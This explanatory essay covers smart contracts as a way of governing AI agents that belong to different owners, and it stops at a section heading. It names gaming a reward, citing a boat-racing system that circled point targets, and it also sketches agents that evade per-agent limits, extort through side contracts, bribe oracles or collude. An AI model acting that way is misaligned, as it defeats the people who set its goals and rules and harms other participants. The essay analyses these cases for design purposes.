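# Smart contracts and machine-enforced rules for groups of AI agents

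## Smart contracts, AI agents and the problem of shared rules

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It can hold money or permissions, and it runs as written whenever someone calls it. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, accounts or payments. Several researchers have proposed using smart contracts to govern AI agents, because agents with different owners now trade, delegate work and share resources, and it isn't obvious who could make rules for all of them.

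The difficulty barely arises inside one company, because the company writes each agent's prompt (the text that instructs the underlying model), reads the logs, and switches off an agent that misbehaves. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal to govern agents through contracts on a public blockchain, notes that the common software frameworks for running several agents together, such as LangGraph and AutoGen, all assume a single owner of this kind. The assumption fails when the agents belong to different companies. In the paper's words, "An agent owned by another party cannot be prompt-constrained." One firm can ask another firm's agent to hold back, but that agent works for its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts), and the first firm cannot check what other instructions the agent has.

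Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, define a society of agents as one whose members must have their own objectives, live under common rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. Agents that meet on the open internet with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes don't qualify, however often they interact. Lee and colleagues think nobody has yet built a society that meets all four conditions. For questions about enforcement, it is enough to define an agent society more loosely as a group of AI agents, often with different owners, that interact repeatedly under shared rules.

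A marketplace operator can write such rules and expel accounts that break them, or a legislature can write them and leave courts to hold the principals liable. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), a chapter on rules for groups of software agents, compares the principal to a business owner whose accountant prepares a government filing, and who still bears the consequences if the filing breaks the rules. Smart contracts instead let participants put rules and money somewhere that none of them runs. *A smart contract model for agent societies* (Tumminelli and Battle, 2018) proposed this for delivery drones that subcontract jobs to one another, some years before agents built on language models could have used it.

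### Where the idea comes from

The term "smart contract" is older than blockchains. The programmer and legal scholar Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined one as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". He wanted to reduce fraud, the cost of arbitration and enforcement, and the need for trusted intermediaries. His best-known example is the vending machine, which releases the goods once the coins are in, so buyer and seller need little trust in each other. The 1994 text gives a more ambitious example, in which a car bought with a bank loan electronically returns control of its keys to the bank if the borrower stops paying. Szabo added that the protocol would need exceptions, so that it doesn't disable the car while someone is driving it at 75 mph on the freeway.

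The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued more broadly in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people, alongside law, social norms and markets, because it determines what they are able to do. He meant this partly as a warning. Whoever writes the code is making rules, and the people who live under those rules have reason to ask how they were made.

Szabo lacked a computer that neither party to a deal controlled. Vitalik Buterin proposed one in 2013, a blockchain called Ethereum that runs arbitrary programs, and the network opened in 2015. The meaning of "smart contract" also shifted. *Smart Contracts*, an encyclopedia entry on the site Libertarianism.org, quotes Buterin's definition of a smart contract as "essentially an automated agent that lives on the Ethereum network", where "agent" means a fixed program with no AI model in it. According to *Smart contracts*,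 a glossary entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, the term now covers any code on a blockchain, whether or not it is a legal contract.

### How a blockchain runs a contract

Ethereum is the most widely used platform for smart contracts, and its workings are typical enough to serve for the rest.

To pay money into a contract, an agent's software prepares a transaction, a short message with the contract's address, the amount, the function to call and its inputs, a ceiling on the fee, and a serial number that stops anyone from replaying the message. The software signs the message with the account's private key and broadcasts it. The transaction waits in a pool with other pending ones. A validator, one of the computers that have locked up money for the right to add to the ledger, takes transactions from the pool, orders them in a block and runs them. The other computers run the same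 block and check that they get the same result. The block later becomes "finalized". According to Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions*, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it after that. Each step of computation costs a fee, measured in units called gas. If a call runs out of gas halfway, the network undoes everything the call changed, and the sender loses the fee.

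A contract has an address and a balance like any other account, plus code and stored data. The documentation's *Introduction to smart contracts* gives a toy example, a cupcake vending machine. It stores the owner's address and a table of how many cupcakes each account has. The purchase function checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain, and only then updates the table. If either check fails, the whole call fails and nothing changes. A separate function restocks the machine, but only when called from the owner's address. Real contracts are longer, but they are built from the same basic operations. They hold assets, keep records, check who is calling and what came with the call, move assets, and call other contracts.

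The design of smart contracts imposes some limits. A contract has no private key and acts only when a transaction reaches it, as *Ethereum accounts* explains, so a deadline can pass and nothing will happen until somebody calls the contract. Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on the chain, although developers often use a fixed contract that forwards calls to a replaceable one. A contract also runs as written only while the validators cooperate. Together they could exclude every transaction addressed to it or change the blockchain's own software.

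An agent takes part by using a private key. The network checks only the signature, so a program can control an ordinary account, even though the documentation describes such accounts as managed by humans. Anyone who has the key can spend the account's funds. To prevent the agent from emptying the account on its own, a principal can keep the funds in a contract that requires several signatures, such as three out of five. New accounts are free to create, so an agent may be able to get around a "per agent" limit by opening several.

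Most schemes for governing agents also use a few further devices:

- A stake is a deposit that an agent locks in a contract. Slashing is the confiscation of that deposit after a breach. The contract may pay the money to someone else or destroy it.
- An oracle is any person, program or procedure that reports off-chain facts, meaning facts from outside the blockchain, to a contract. Contracts need oracles because all the computers must get identical results from identical inputs. If each fetched a price from a website for itself, one might get 3 and another 7, and they could no longer agree on the ledger. The sample oracle in the documentation page *Oracles* has three appointed reporters and accepts an answer once two of them match.
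- A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose funds and rules are run by smart contracts, usually through votes by holders of a token. The most famous of them, The DAO, lost over 60 million dollars in 2016 through a flaw in its code.

### Prevention and sanction

A system can make a forbidden act impossible, or it can leave the act possible and respond when it happens. The subject of machine enforcement depends on this distinction, which researchers drew for groups of software agents long before anyone could build those agents on language models. Noriega and colleagues credit it, in this technical setting, to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. Researchers call the first approach "regimentation", and Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, reserve "enforcement" for the second. Since ordinary usage counts both as enforcement, "prevention"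 and "sanction" are clearer names.

An electronic institution is a software environment that outside agents may enter and leave, and whose designers do not control how those agents make decisions. A firm dealing with other firms' AI agents is in a similar position. In AMELI, a program for running such institutions, a component called a governor filters each agent's actions and lets through only those that the rules permit, so an agent cannot make an illegal bid even if it tries.

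The governor can control only what happens inside the system. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can guarantee that an account never goes below zero because the balance is an entry in the bank's own records. The software cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so the bank can only respond when the cheque comes in.

Criado and colleagues examined a harder case in mWater, a simulated market for water rights modelled on Spanish regulation. One rule requires the parties to register every transfer within fifteen days, but another leaves it to them to start the registration. If a farmer sells a right and neither side registers the sale, the market's records still show the seller as the owner. The software can't detect this breach, because the breach is a failure to enter something into it. The problem becomes apparent when two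 people try to use the same water. Criado and colleagues therefore added a grievance procedure that lets users who notice a violation bring a complaint.

Where prevention is possible, it seems better than sanctions for rules that protect the system's own integrity. For other rules, a designer may want to leave room for violations because, as Criado and colleagues point out, an agent sometimes breaks a rule for the good of the organisation. Szabo's car on the freeway is an example of the same problem. With sanctions, someone can consider the agent's reason and waive or reduce the penalty, but prevention blocks the act before anyone can hear that reason.

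### Twenty agents and one data service

To illustrate the difference, suppose twenty AI agents, each belonging to a different firm, share a data service that can answer 1,000 queries an hour. Each agent stakes 200 dollars in a smart contract, for a total of 4,000 dollars. Rule A allows each agent 50 queries an hour, and Rule B forbids reselling the data.

Rule A suits a contract well. The contract keeps a list of the twenty admitted addresses and counts each one's queries in the current hour. To make a query, an agent first calls the contract. If the agent's count is below 50, the contract adds one and records a permit. The data service has a gateway, a program that reads the blockchain and answers only queries that have a permit. An agent's fifty-first call in an hour fails, so it gets no permit and no data. Since twenty times 50 is exactly 1,000, no agent can crowd out another. Because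 this setup prevents excess queries, nobody has to detect them, and the 200 dollars are not needed.

The data cannot sit in the contract itself because, as Narayanan stresses in the lecture slides *Ethereum and smart contracts*, a blockchain restricts who may write to the shared record but lets everyone read it. The data therefore stay on an ordinary server, and Rule A holds only if the gateway is the sole way to reach them. An operator could break the rule without touching the contract by secretly answering a favoured client through another route. The contract also counts keys, which do not correspond exactly to agents. A firm that got two addresses onto the list would have 100 queries an hour, and an agent with queries to spare could make them for another agent. Somebody therefore has to check off-chain who is behind each address before it goes on the list.

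Cost is another problem. In the worked example in *Transactions*, the fee for the simplest transfer is 0.0042 ether. At that rate 1,000 permits would cost 4.2 ether every hour, and a call to a contract uses more gas than a plain transfer. Fees vary widely and cheaper networks exist, but Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, reject one transaction per request as too slow and too expensive for services of this sort. Their design is the closest real one to the invented case. A user deposits money in a contract once, for instance 100 dollars for 500 queries to a language model, then sends each query straight to the server with a numbered ticket and a proof that the deposit covers it.

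The ingenious part is what happens to a user who spends one ticket twice. Each user has a secret number *k*. For each ticket, the user's software derives a second number *a* from *k* and the ticket number. The software also turns the query's text into a number *x*, and sends *x* along with

y = k + a·x

This is the equation of a straight line, and each query discloses one point on it. Many lines pass through one point, so *k* stays hidden. A second, different query on the same ticket discloses another point, which gives a = (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂), and *k* follows by subtraction. Anyone who has *k* can prove the breach to the contract and claim the deposit. *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) describes the general form, which allows each member a fixed number of signals per period. Rule A is the case where the number is 50 and the period is an hour.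 Here the contract imposes a sanction, since an agent can still send the extra query and lose its deposit, but no witness or judge is needed because the proof is arithmetic.

One commenter on the proposal objected that OpenAI already sells credits without a blockchain. The objection is fair for Rule A alone, since a counter on the operator's own server would be enough if the twenty firms trusted the operator to keep an honest count and leave the limits unchanged. With the contract, the operator controls neither the stakes nor the published limits.

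Rule B is a different matter. An agent makes its 50 permitted queries, saves the answers on its own firm's server, and sells a copy to a twenty-first firm, which pays by bank transfer. Every transaction that reached the contract was in order. The copying and the sale took place elsewhere, and the contract has no record of either. Even if the buyer had paid on the same blockchain, the ledger would show money moving between two addresses and give no hint of what it was for. The glossary entry in *Internet Policy Review* puts the general point flatly: where an obligation depends on something outside the blockchain, no blockchain can guarantee that anyone performs it. (Other rules resist coding for a different reason, that nobody can state them exactly enough.)

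So for Rule B the contract can only hold the stake and wait for a report. Crapis and Buterin describe a similar arrangement, a second deposit that the server may destroy if a user breaks its usage policy, for example by asking for help building a weapon. The server is not allowed to keep the money, so it gains nothing directly from a false accusation. But in their case the evidence is in the query the server receives, whereas a reseller's queries look like everybody else's.

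The twenty firms are therefore in roughly the same position as the water users of mWater. Someone has to find the data on sale, work out which of the twenty agents they came from, and persuade whoever serves as the oracle. If one reseller in four is caught this way, the 200-dollar stake lowers the expected profit from reselling by 50 dollars, and an agent that would otherwise make more than that still profits. If the oracle names the wrong agent, the contract will still slash that agent's stake.

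## Game theory: what binding commitments can guarantee

Game theory offers a way to check whether a contract would change what self-interested parties do. An analyst writes down each party's options and payoffs, then checks whether anyone could do better by acting differently. This assumes that agents understand the payoffs and choose the option with the highest payoff, which agents built on language models may not do. But if a contract fails even under that assumption, using more capable agents won't fix it.

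### A payment that changes the game

Suppose two agents with different owners agree to swap data. Each can cooperate by sending good data or defect by sending junk. Each gains 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator gains 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects gains 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents defect and gain 1 each, though they would have gained 2 each by cooperating.

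Now let both agents put deposits into a smart contract that moves 1.5 from a lone defector to the cooperator.

| Choices | Payoffs without the contract (first agent, second agent) | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Only the first defects | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now pays 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. It has become the dominant strategy. There is nothing special about 1.5. With a payment of *t*, cooperation is dominant if 2 > 3 − *t* and *t* > 1, and both conditions come to the same thing, so any payment above 1 will do. (The contract also has to know who sent junk, which is an off-chain fact.)

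The payment binds only agents that have signed. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, an agent that refuses gets 1 instead of 2, so it has a good reason to sign. It may still refuse because its principal distrusts the code or it hopes for a better split.

With three agents, refusing to sign a binding contract can be more profitable than signing. Suppose each agent can contribute 1 to improve a shared tool, and each contribution is worth 0.6 to every agent. If all three contribute, each ends up with 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8. If two bind themselves to contribute and the third refuses, those two get 0.2 each and the third gets 1.2. A clause that cancels the deal unless all three sign removes the gain from refusing only if the other two don't then sign a new contract between themselves. Signing one would give them 0.2 each instead of 0, and if the third agent expects them to do that, it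 will refuse.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

An agent can also let a program choose its action based on the program the other side has chosen. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, which runs once with the text of the other player's program as input. In the prisoner's dilemma, consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both agents submit it, both cooperate and get 2 each. If one agent submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the agent that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium, and it requires no side payments or future dealings. Tennenholtz proved that the same method supports any combination of strategies that gives each player at least its security level, the payoff below which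 the others cannot push it.

Folk theorems usually concern games repeated without end, where the threat of future punishment can sustain almost any outcome. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues, proves a similar result for two-player games played once, in which players can make binding commitments. If each player's commitment depends on the other's, there may be no answer to what either will do. The paper avoids this problem by giving each player a list of commitment devices and fixing in advance which action each device takes against each device on the other list. Players can also choose not to commit. Every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their security level, the payoff each can guarantee whatever the other does, is then an equilibrium outcome.

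"Feasible" here includes averages produced by a lottery, and this allows some lopsided deals. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the security level is 1. Suppose that with probability 40 per cent the first agent defects while the second cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. The first agent then averages 2.4 and the second 1.2. To run the lottery, each agent's device names a number from 0 to 4, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 5 decides the outcome, with 0 and 1 standing for the unequal one. As long as one agent picks at random, the other can't bias the result. Any device outside the scheme meets defection, so the second agent does better to accept 1.2 than to hold out for 1. (On a blockchain, where everyone can read what the first agent submits, both would have to lodge their numbers in sealed form before opening them.)

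So the theorem guarantees that a good outcome is available, but it doesn't determine which good outcome the agents will reach. Two agents that could both gain from a contract may still disagree about which contract to sign.

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) point out a practical drawback of the older models. Even with two players and two actions, there are infinitely many programs to choose from, and each has to specify what to do against every other program. Their model instead lets an agent commit to a reaction function, a rule that depends only on what the other agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma there are just four: always cooperate, always defect, match the other agent, or do the opposite.

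An outcome can happen only if it is consistent with everyone's rule. Such an outcome is called a fixed point. If both agents commit to matching each other, there are two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a set of commitments by the fixed point it likes best, and that an equilibrium must have one fixed point that is best for everybody. Here that is mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2. An agent that switches to "always defect" leaves mutual defection as the only fixed point and gets 1. If it switches to "do the opposite", no fixed point exists, because one agent must match and the other must differ. In the model, players rank that case below every real outcome. A working contract would presumably return the deposits, which would leave each agent with 1 and give it no reason to switch.

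They also prove that every game of this kind has an equilibrium, provided the players know one another's payoffs and have finitely many actions. With two players, the second commits to its best reply to each action the first could take, and the first commits to the action that works out best for it given those replies. The first cannot gain by changing its rule, because the second would still respond with one of those replies, and the first has already chosen the best outcome they allow. The second cannot gain either, because the first player's action is fixed and the second is already giving its best reply. With more players, one can put them in order and repeat the argument for each in turn.

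Matching also has an advantage that Gudmundsson and Hougaard call safety. An agent that matches never cooperates with a defector, so it never gets less than 1. For the shared tool, a safe rule is to contribute the average of the other two agents' contributions, rounded down. Each agent then pays only if both of the others pay. If one commits to never paying, the other two pay nothing either, so it gains nothing by free-riding. Rounding up would not work, because two agents could then go on contributing while the third paid nothing.

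Gudmundsson and Hougaard sketch a coordinating contract that collects deposits and reaction functions, computes a fixed point, makes the resulting payments and returns whatever is left. They expect computing the fixed point to be the bottleneck, though it is easy when no agent's reaction function has it give less as others give more. The scheme seems best suited to investments, where the deposit itself is the action. A promise to send good data is harder to enforce, because holding a deposit doesn't let the contract force the agent to send anything.

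### What one contract can learn about another

Tennenholtz's program only has to check whether two texts are identical, which is easy on Ethereum. A contract can request the hash of the code at another address, a short number computed from that code, and compare it with the hash it expects.

No program can perfectly predict whether arbitrary code will cooperate. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite, and the predictor would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. But Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) observe in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* that the theorem doesn't rule out a contract that demands one exact piece of code from the other side, because the contract doesn't need to predict what that code does.

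Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas every call on Ethereum stops when its gas runs out. In principle, one could therefore test a contract by trying every input in every state, but real contracts have far too many combinations to try. People can still prove things about particular contracts, especially ones written to be easy to analyse, but they can't have a general checker that accepts every trustworthy contract and rejects all the others.

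Exact matching also fails if two firms write cooperative programs that differ by even one character, because both programs will then defect. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that tolerates such differences. With some small probability it cooperates, and otherwise it runs the other program to see how it would respond and copies the result. Two such programs keep calling each other until one happens to cooperate, and each earlier call then copies that cooperation. Their text can differ, but each must be able to run the other, which costs gas on a blockchain.

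Matching fingerprints can also mislead. Two contracts with identical code may store different data, including different owners. If the code forwards calls to a replaceable contract, the fingerprint doesn't show what code will run later. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the AI agent behind the contract, because the agent's model and prompt are on its principal's server, not on the chain.

### How large a deposit has to be

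When a contract can't prevent a breach, it has to make the breach unprofitable. Let *g* be what an agent gains from a breach, *S* its stake, and *p* the probability that it loses the stake as a result. Breaking the rule brings *g* − *pS* on average, and keeping it brings 0. So the stake deters the agent if

p · S > g

Rule B, the ban on reselling data, has a stake of 200 dollars. If reselling brings in 30 dollars, the chance of detection has to exceed 30/200, or 15 per cent, so catching one reseller in four would be enough to deter it.

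*p* is the probability of finding the data on sale, tracing them and convincing the oracle. If each step succeeds half the time, given that the earlier ones did, *p* is only 12.5 per cent and reselling is profitable.

Repetition doesn't change the threshold. An agent that resells every month until it loses its stake lasts 1/*p* months on average and earns *g*/*p*, so it loses money overall only if *g*/*p* is less than *S*, which is the same condition. This calculation leaves out that the agent may also lose its place in the group, which strengthens deterrence, and that the penalty comes later than the profits, which weakens it.

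Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence, because an agent that may lose its stake anyway has less reason to behave. If an honest agent loses its stake with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) · *S* > *g*. With *f* at 5 per cent, *p* in the example must exceed 20 per cent instead of 15. Honest agents also lose an average of 10 dollars each to mistakes. If one of the twenty agents is a reseller with a 25 per cent chance of losing its stake, the group should expect 0.25 correct confiscations and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 wrong ones, so about four in five confiscations would be wrong.

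Raising the stake makes this worse. At 2,000 dollars, deterrence is much stronger, but an honest agent expects to lose 100 dollars to mistakes, so a firm that values the service at 80 dollars would leave. Spending the money on more accurate detection may be better, or requiring accusers to put up deposits, although deposits also discourage accusers who are right but can't prove it.

Sometimes no realistic stake is large enough to deter a breach. If the reseller finds ten buyers at 30 dollars each, it makes 300 dollars and loses only 200 even if it is certain to be caught. For a breach worth 10,000 dollars, with detection at 25 per cent and no false accusations, each agent would have to lock up more than 40,000 dollars, and the twenty together more than 800,000. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes the general difficulty that people who cannot pay for the harm they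 might cause have too little reason to avoid it. A smart contract can take only what is locked in it, whereas a court can also go after the principal's other assets. Fines also work only if the agent or its principal cares about the money.

### Threats, bribes and collusion

Commitment can help agents extort as well as cooperate. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a game in which one agent chooses whether to give its coin to a second agent, which can then destroy them both. Normally the first agent keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out such a threat. This outcome is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came. But if the second agent can first commit itself to automatic destruction unless it receives the coin, the threat becomes credible and the first agent hands the coin over.

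Something similar could happen with an ordinary escrow contract. Suppose two agents each deposit 100 dollars, and the contract returns the money only when both approve. One agent gives its vote to a second contract, which will approve only if the other agent first pays 90 dollars. The victim then does better to pay 90 dollars and recover 100 than to refuse and lose its deposit. If the extortionist had kept its vote, the demand would be a bluff, because refusing to approve would cost it 100 dollars too. The escrow's designer could remove the threat by having the contract refund both deposits after thirty days, but in a real trade a dishonest party might then escape its obligations by waiting for the refund.

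Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, call such an additional contract a side contract. Designers usually analyse a contract as if participants could take only the actions it lists, but participants on a blockchain can also deploy their own contracts to act for them. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, doesn't necessarily catch the problem. The extortion works even though the escrow contract above does exactly what its designer wanted.

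Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when participants can make absolute commitments, in any order. (The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets in which one firm moves first.) They compared two published escrow designs with the same purpose and found that only one was resilient. In the other, the seller can use a commitment to force a buyer who has received the goods to dispute the delivery, and the buyer loses its deposit.

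For two participants who can see every earlier move, a quick algorithm tests for resilience by working backwards from the end of the game and recording which outcomes the committing agent can impose. In the coin game, the other agent can force the victim to hand over the coin, because the victim's resulting payoff of 0 is better than destruction. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that with more participants the test is NP-hard, even when only one agent can commit. Nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems that stays fast as they grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Landis and Schwartzbach also show that a game that resists commitments by some number of agents resists commitments by fewer. A designer who can establish resilience when all participants can commit therefore doesn't have to guess how many will use side contracts.

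The first agent to commit generally has the advantage. If the coin's owner had irrevocably committed to keeping it, and the other agent had seen this, a threat would have been pointless. But an agent that commits too early may not know what the other has already done, and two incompatible commitments could destroy both deposits. AI agents that can deploy contracts in seconds might well race to commit first.

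Bribery works in a similar way. In 2015 Buterin described the "P + epsilon attack" on systems that pay people for voting with the majority. Suppose three reporters decide by majority whether an agent broke Rule B, and each earns 10 dollars for being on the winning side. The guilty agent deploys a contract that promises 11 dollars to anyone who votes "innocent" and loses. If the other two vote "guilty", a reporter now gets 11 dollars for lying and 10 for telling the truth. If the other two lie, it gets 10 dollars for lying and nothing for telling the truth. If they split, its own vote decides and it earns 10 dollars either way. Lying therefore never earns less than telling the truth, and it earns more unless the other two split. If all three lie, "innocent" wins and the agent pays no bribes. At most one reporter can lie and lose, so a deposit of 11 dollars could protect a stake of 200. The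 attack may fail if reporters care about their reputations or if someone can appeal, but the reporters' fees alone don't make them honest.

A side contract can also organise collusion, and Landis and Schwartzbach found an example in how blockchains sell block space. Their attack lets one user get a transaction into the next block at almost no cost, while other users enter a lottery for the remaining places. It works against simple auctions and against EIP-1559, Ethereum's fee mechanism.

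A simplified example shows why the others would go along. Suppose a block has room for two transactions, and four users value a place at 10, 9, 8 and 7 dollars. In an ordinary auction, the first two win and pay about 8 each, so they gain 2 and 1, and the others gain nothing. Suppose instead that the first user deploys a contract that will bid as usual unless the other three deploy a specified contract, under which they bid next to nothing and draw lots for the second place. The user who values a place at 9 now expects to gain 3 instead of 1, and the other two expect more than 2 each instead of nothing. All four are better off, and whoever produces the block loses about 16 dollars. But if the second user valued a place at 30, it would refuse, because it would be giving up a sure gain of 22 for an expected gain of 10. The attack therefore needs valuations that are fairly close together. Landis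 and Schwartzbach show that, at certain levels of congestion, valuations drawn from two standard distributions almost always meet this condition.

For the users, this is successful cooperation. But the prisoner's dilemma could equally describe two sellers, where "cooperate" means "keep the price high" and the customers are not players in the game. A contract that fines a seller for undercutting the other would then enforce a cartel agreement, which courts generally refuse to do. A game-theoretic proof that a contract can hold a group to its agreement therefore doesn't show that the agreement is good for people outside the group.

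### What the guarantee rests on

All these results assume that the contract will run as written. Gudmundsson and Hougaard say the commitment is only as strong as the network's cryptographic security. It also depends on the validators, whoever holds the keys, and the code being free of bugs.

Validators also respond to incentives, and the economist Eric Budish argued in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) that keeping them honest is expensive. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add blocks, and competition drives their spending up to roughly what they earn. An attacker who controls slightly more computing power than everyone else can rewrite recent history, and has to pay for that power only during the attack. If miners earn 100,000 dollars an hour, a ten-hour attack costs about a million dollars, less whatever the attacker earns from mining. The network therefore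 has to keep paying miners enough that an attack would cost more than the largest theft it would make possible. Budish allows that an attack costs far more if it destroys the value of the attacker's specialised equipment.

Ethereum replaced mining in 2022 with validators who lock up ether, and it can confiscate the deposits of those who sign contradictory blocks. This applies the deterrence condition to the people who run the chain. Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden proved in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) that such a design can make attacks expensive without hurting honest validators. Their result requires that messages arrive within a known time, validators stay reliably active and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake. When messages may be delayed unpredictably, the limit falls to one third. The relevant gain is the total that an attacker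 could take from all contracts at once. Nobody would attack Ethereum for the twenty firms' 4,000 dollars, but a small chain run by a handful of companies might be cheap to corrupt.

If a contract returns an agent's stake on Friday unless an accusation arrives first, an attacker may be able to protect the stake without rewriting anything, by keeping the accusation out of the blocks until Friday. Longer deadlines make this harder. Users and validators can also agree openly to override a contract. After the theft from The DAO in 2016, Ethereum adopted a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's software, to undo the damage. Some users refused the change, and the chain split in two.

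Key security is a more everyday weakness. Someone who steals an agent's key can empty its account, and can also break rules in its name and make it lose its stake. An agent tricked into signing can suffer the same losses, because its signature is genuine.

The mathematics behind the signatures is another possible weakness, though until recently it hardly seemed a concern. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was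 new and valid but would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

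It is less clear whether they affect Ethereum. An ordinary Ethereum account signs with a 256-bit elliptic curve, as many other systems do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a sign that such curves may be broken. This is an inference, and no agency has confirmed it. If Valsorda is right, an attacker who can break these curves could forge an agent's signature without stealing its key.

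The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, was more reassuring about ordinary accounts. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation considered the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe. However, on 6 December the Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. On the same day, EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* reported a warning from Buterin, who thought that BLS12-381, the curve with which validators sign blocks, had left the "comfortable security range" and that nation-states might be able to break it. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the Foundation meant only that the chain is safe from ordinary attackers for now.

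The ticket scheme of Crapis and Buterin also uses the kind of cryptographic proof that privacy applications depend on, so anyone building it would need to check which curve the software uses. Weak cryptography may be hardest to replace in contracts whose code cannot be changed. A hard fork can give ordinary accounts and validators a new kind of signature, but if a contract's fixed code relies on a broken proof system, nobody can edit it, and users have to withdraw their money before an attacker does.

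## Contract theory: which rules can be written as code

Even a perfectly secure blockchain enforces only the rule as written, which may not be the rule the parties needed. Economists and lawyers were studying this problem in ordinary contracts long before blockchain contracts existed.

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Hardly any contract does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The promise doesn't mention rot or hurricanes, but the buyer doesn't expect to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't expect to owe any peas if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties could add clauses for these cases and for others, such as strikes and closed roads, but eventually another clause would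 cost more to write than it is likely to save.

Other gaps would remain no matter how much the parties wrote. Both sides may know a fact that neither can prove to a court, such as how hard a consultant tried. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. Parties also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same difficulty when they write a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mistakes, like gaps in contracts, as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

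They also explain why people manage with incomplete contracts. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover on the same terms walks around it. She knows that a court, her employer or her own conscience would count breaking it against her, so her contract in effect has an implied term about vases. A smart contract has only its express terms. If it pays an agent per box, it pays the same whether or not the agent breaks the vase. The agent may still take care, because of how its developers trained it or because its principal fears a lawsuit, but the contract gives it no reason to.

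### Three obstacles

A rule can be hard to code because it depends on an off-chain fact. For example, two firms may agree that a payment falls due when a car arrives. The condition is clear, but someone has to report the arrival to the contract.

A rule can also contain an open-ended term. Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, considers a firm that hires a sales agent and requires the agent to use "commercially reasonable efforts". Even if the firm recorded every call the agent made, the two could still disagree about whether the effort was reasonable.

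Finally, a case may arise that nobody foresaw. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) gives an example in which one party promises to deliver a widget on Friday for 100 dollars, or pay 150 dollars in damages. On Tuesday a hurricane destroys its factory. The contract's words are clear, and it is easy to confirm that the widget was not delivered. A court might still decide that the parties would have made an exception for hurricanes, whereas code would take the 150 dollars.

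A remedy for one of these obstacles may not help with the others. A sensor could report the car's arrival, but it could not determine whether a sales agent's efforts were reasonable or who should bear the cost of a hurricane.

### Turning "do not deceive" into code

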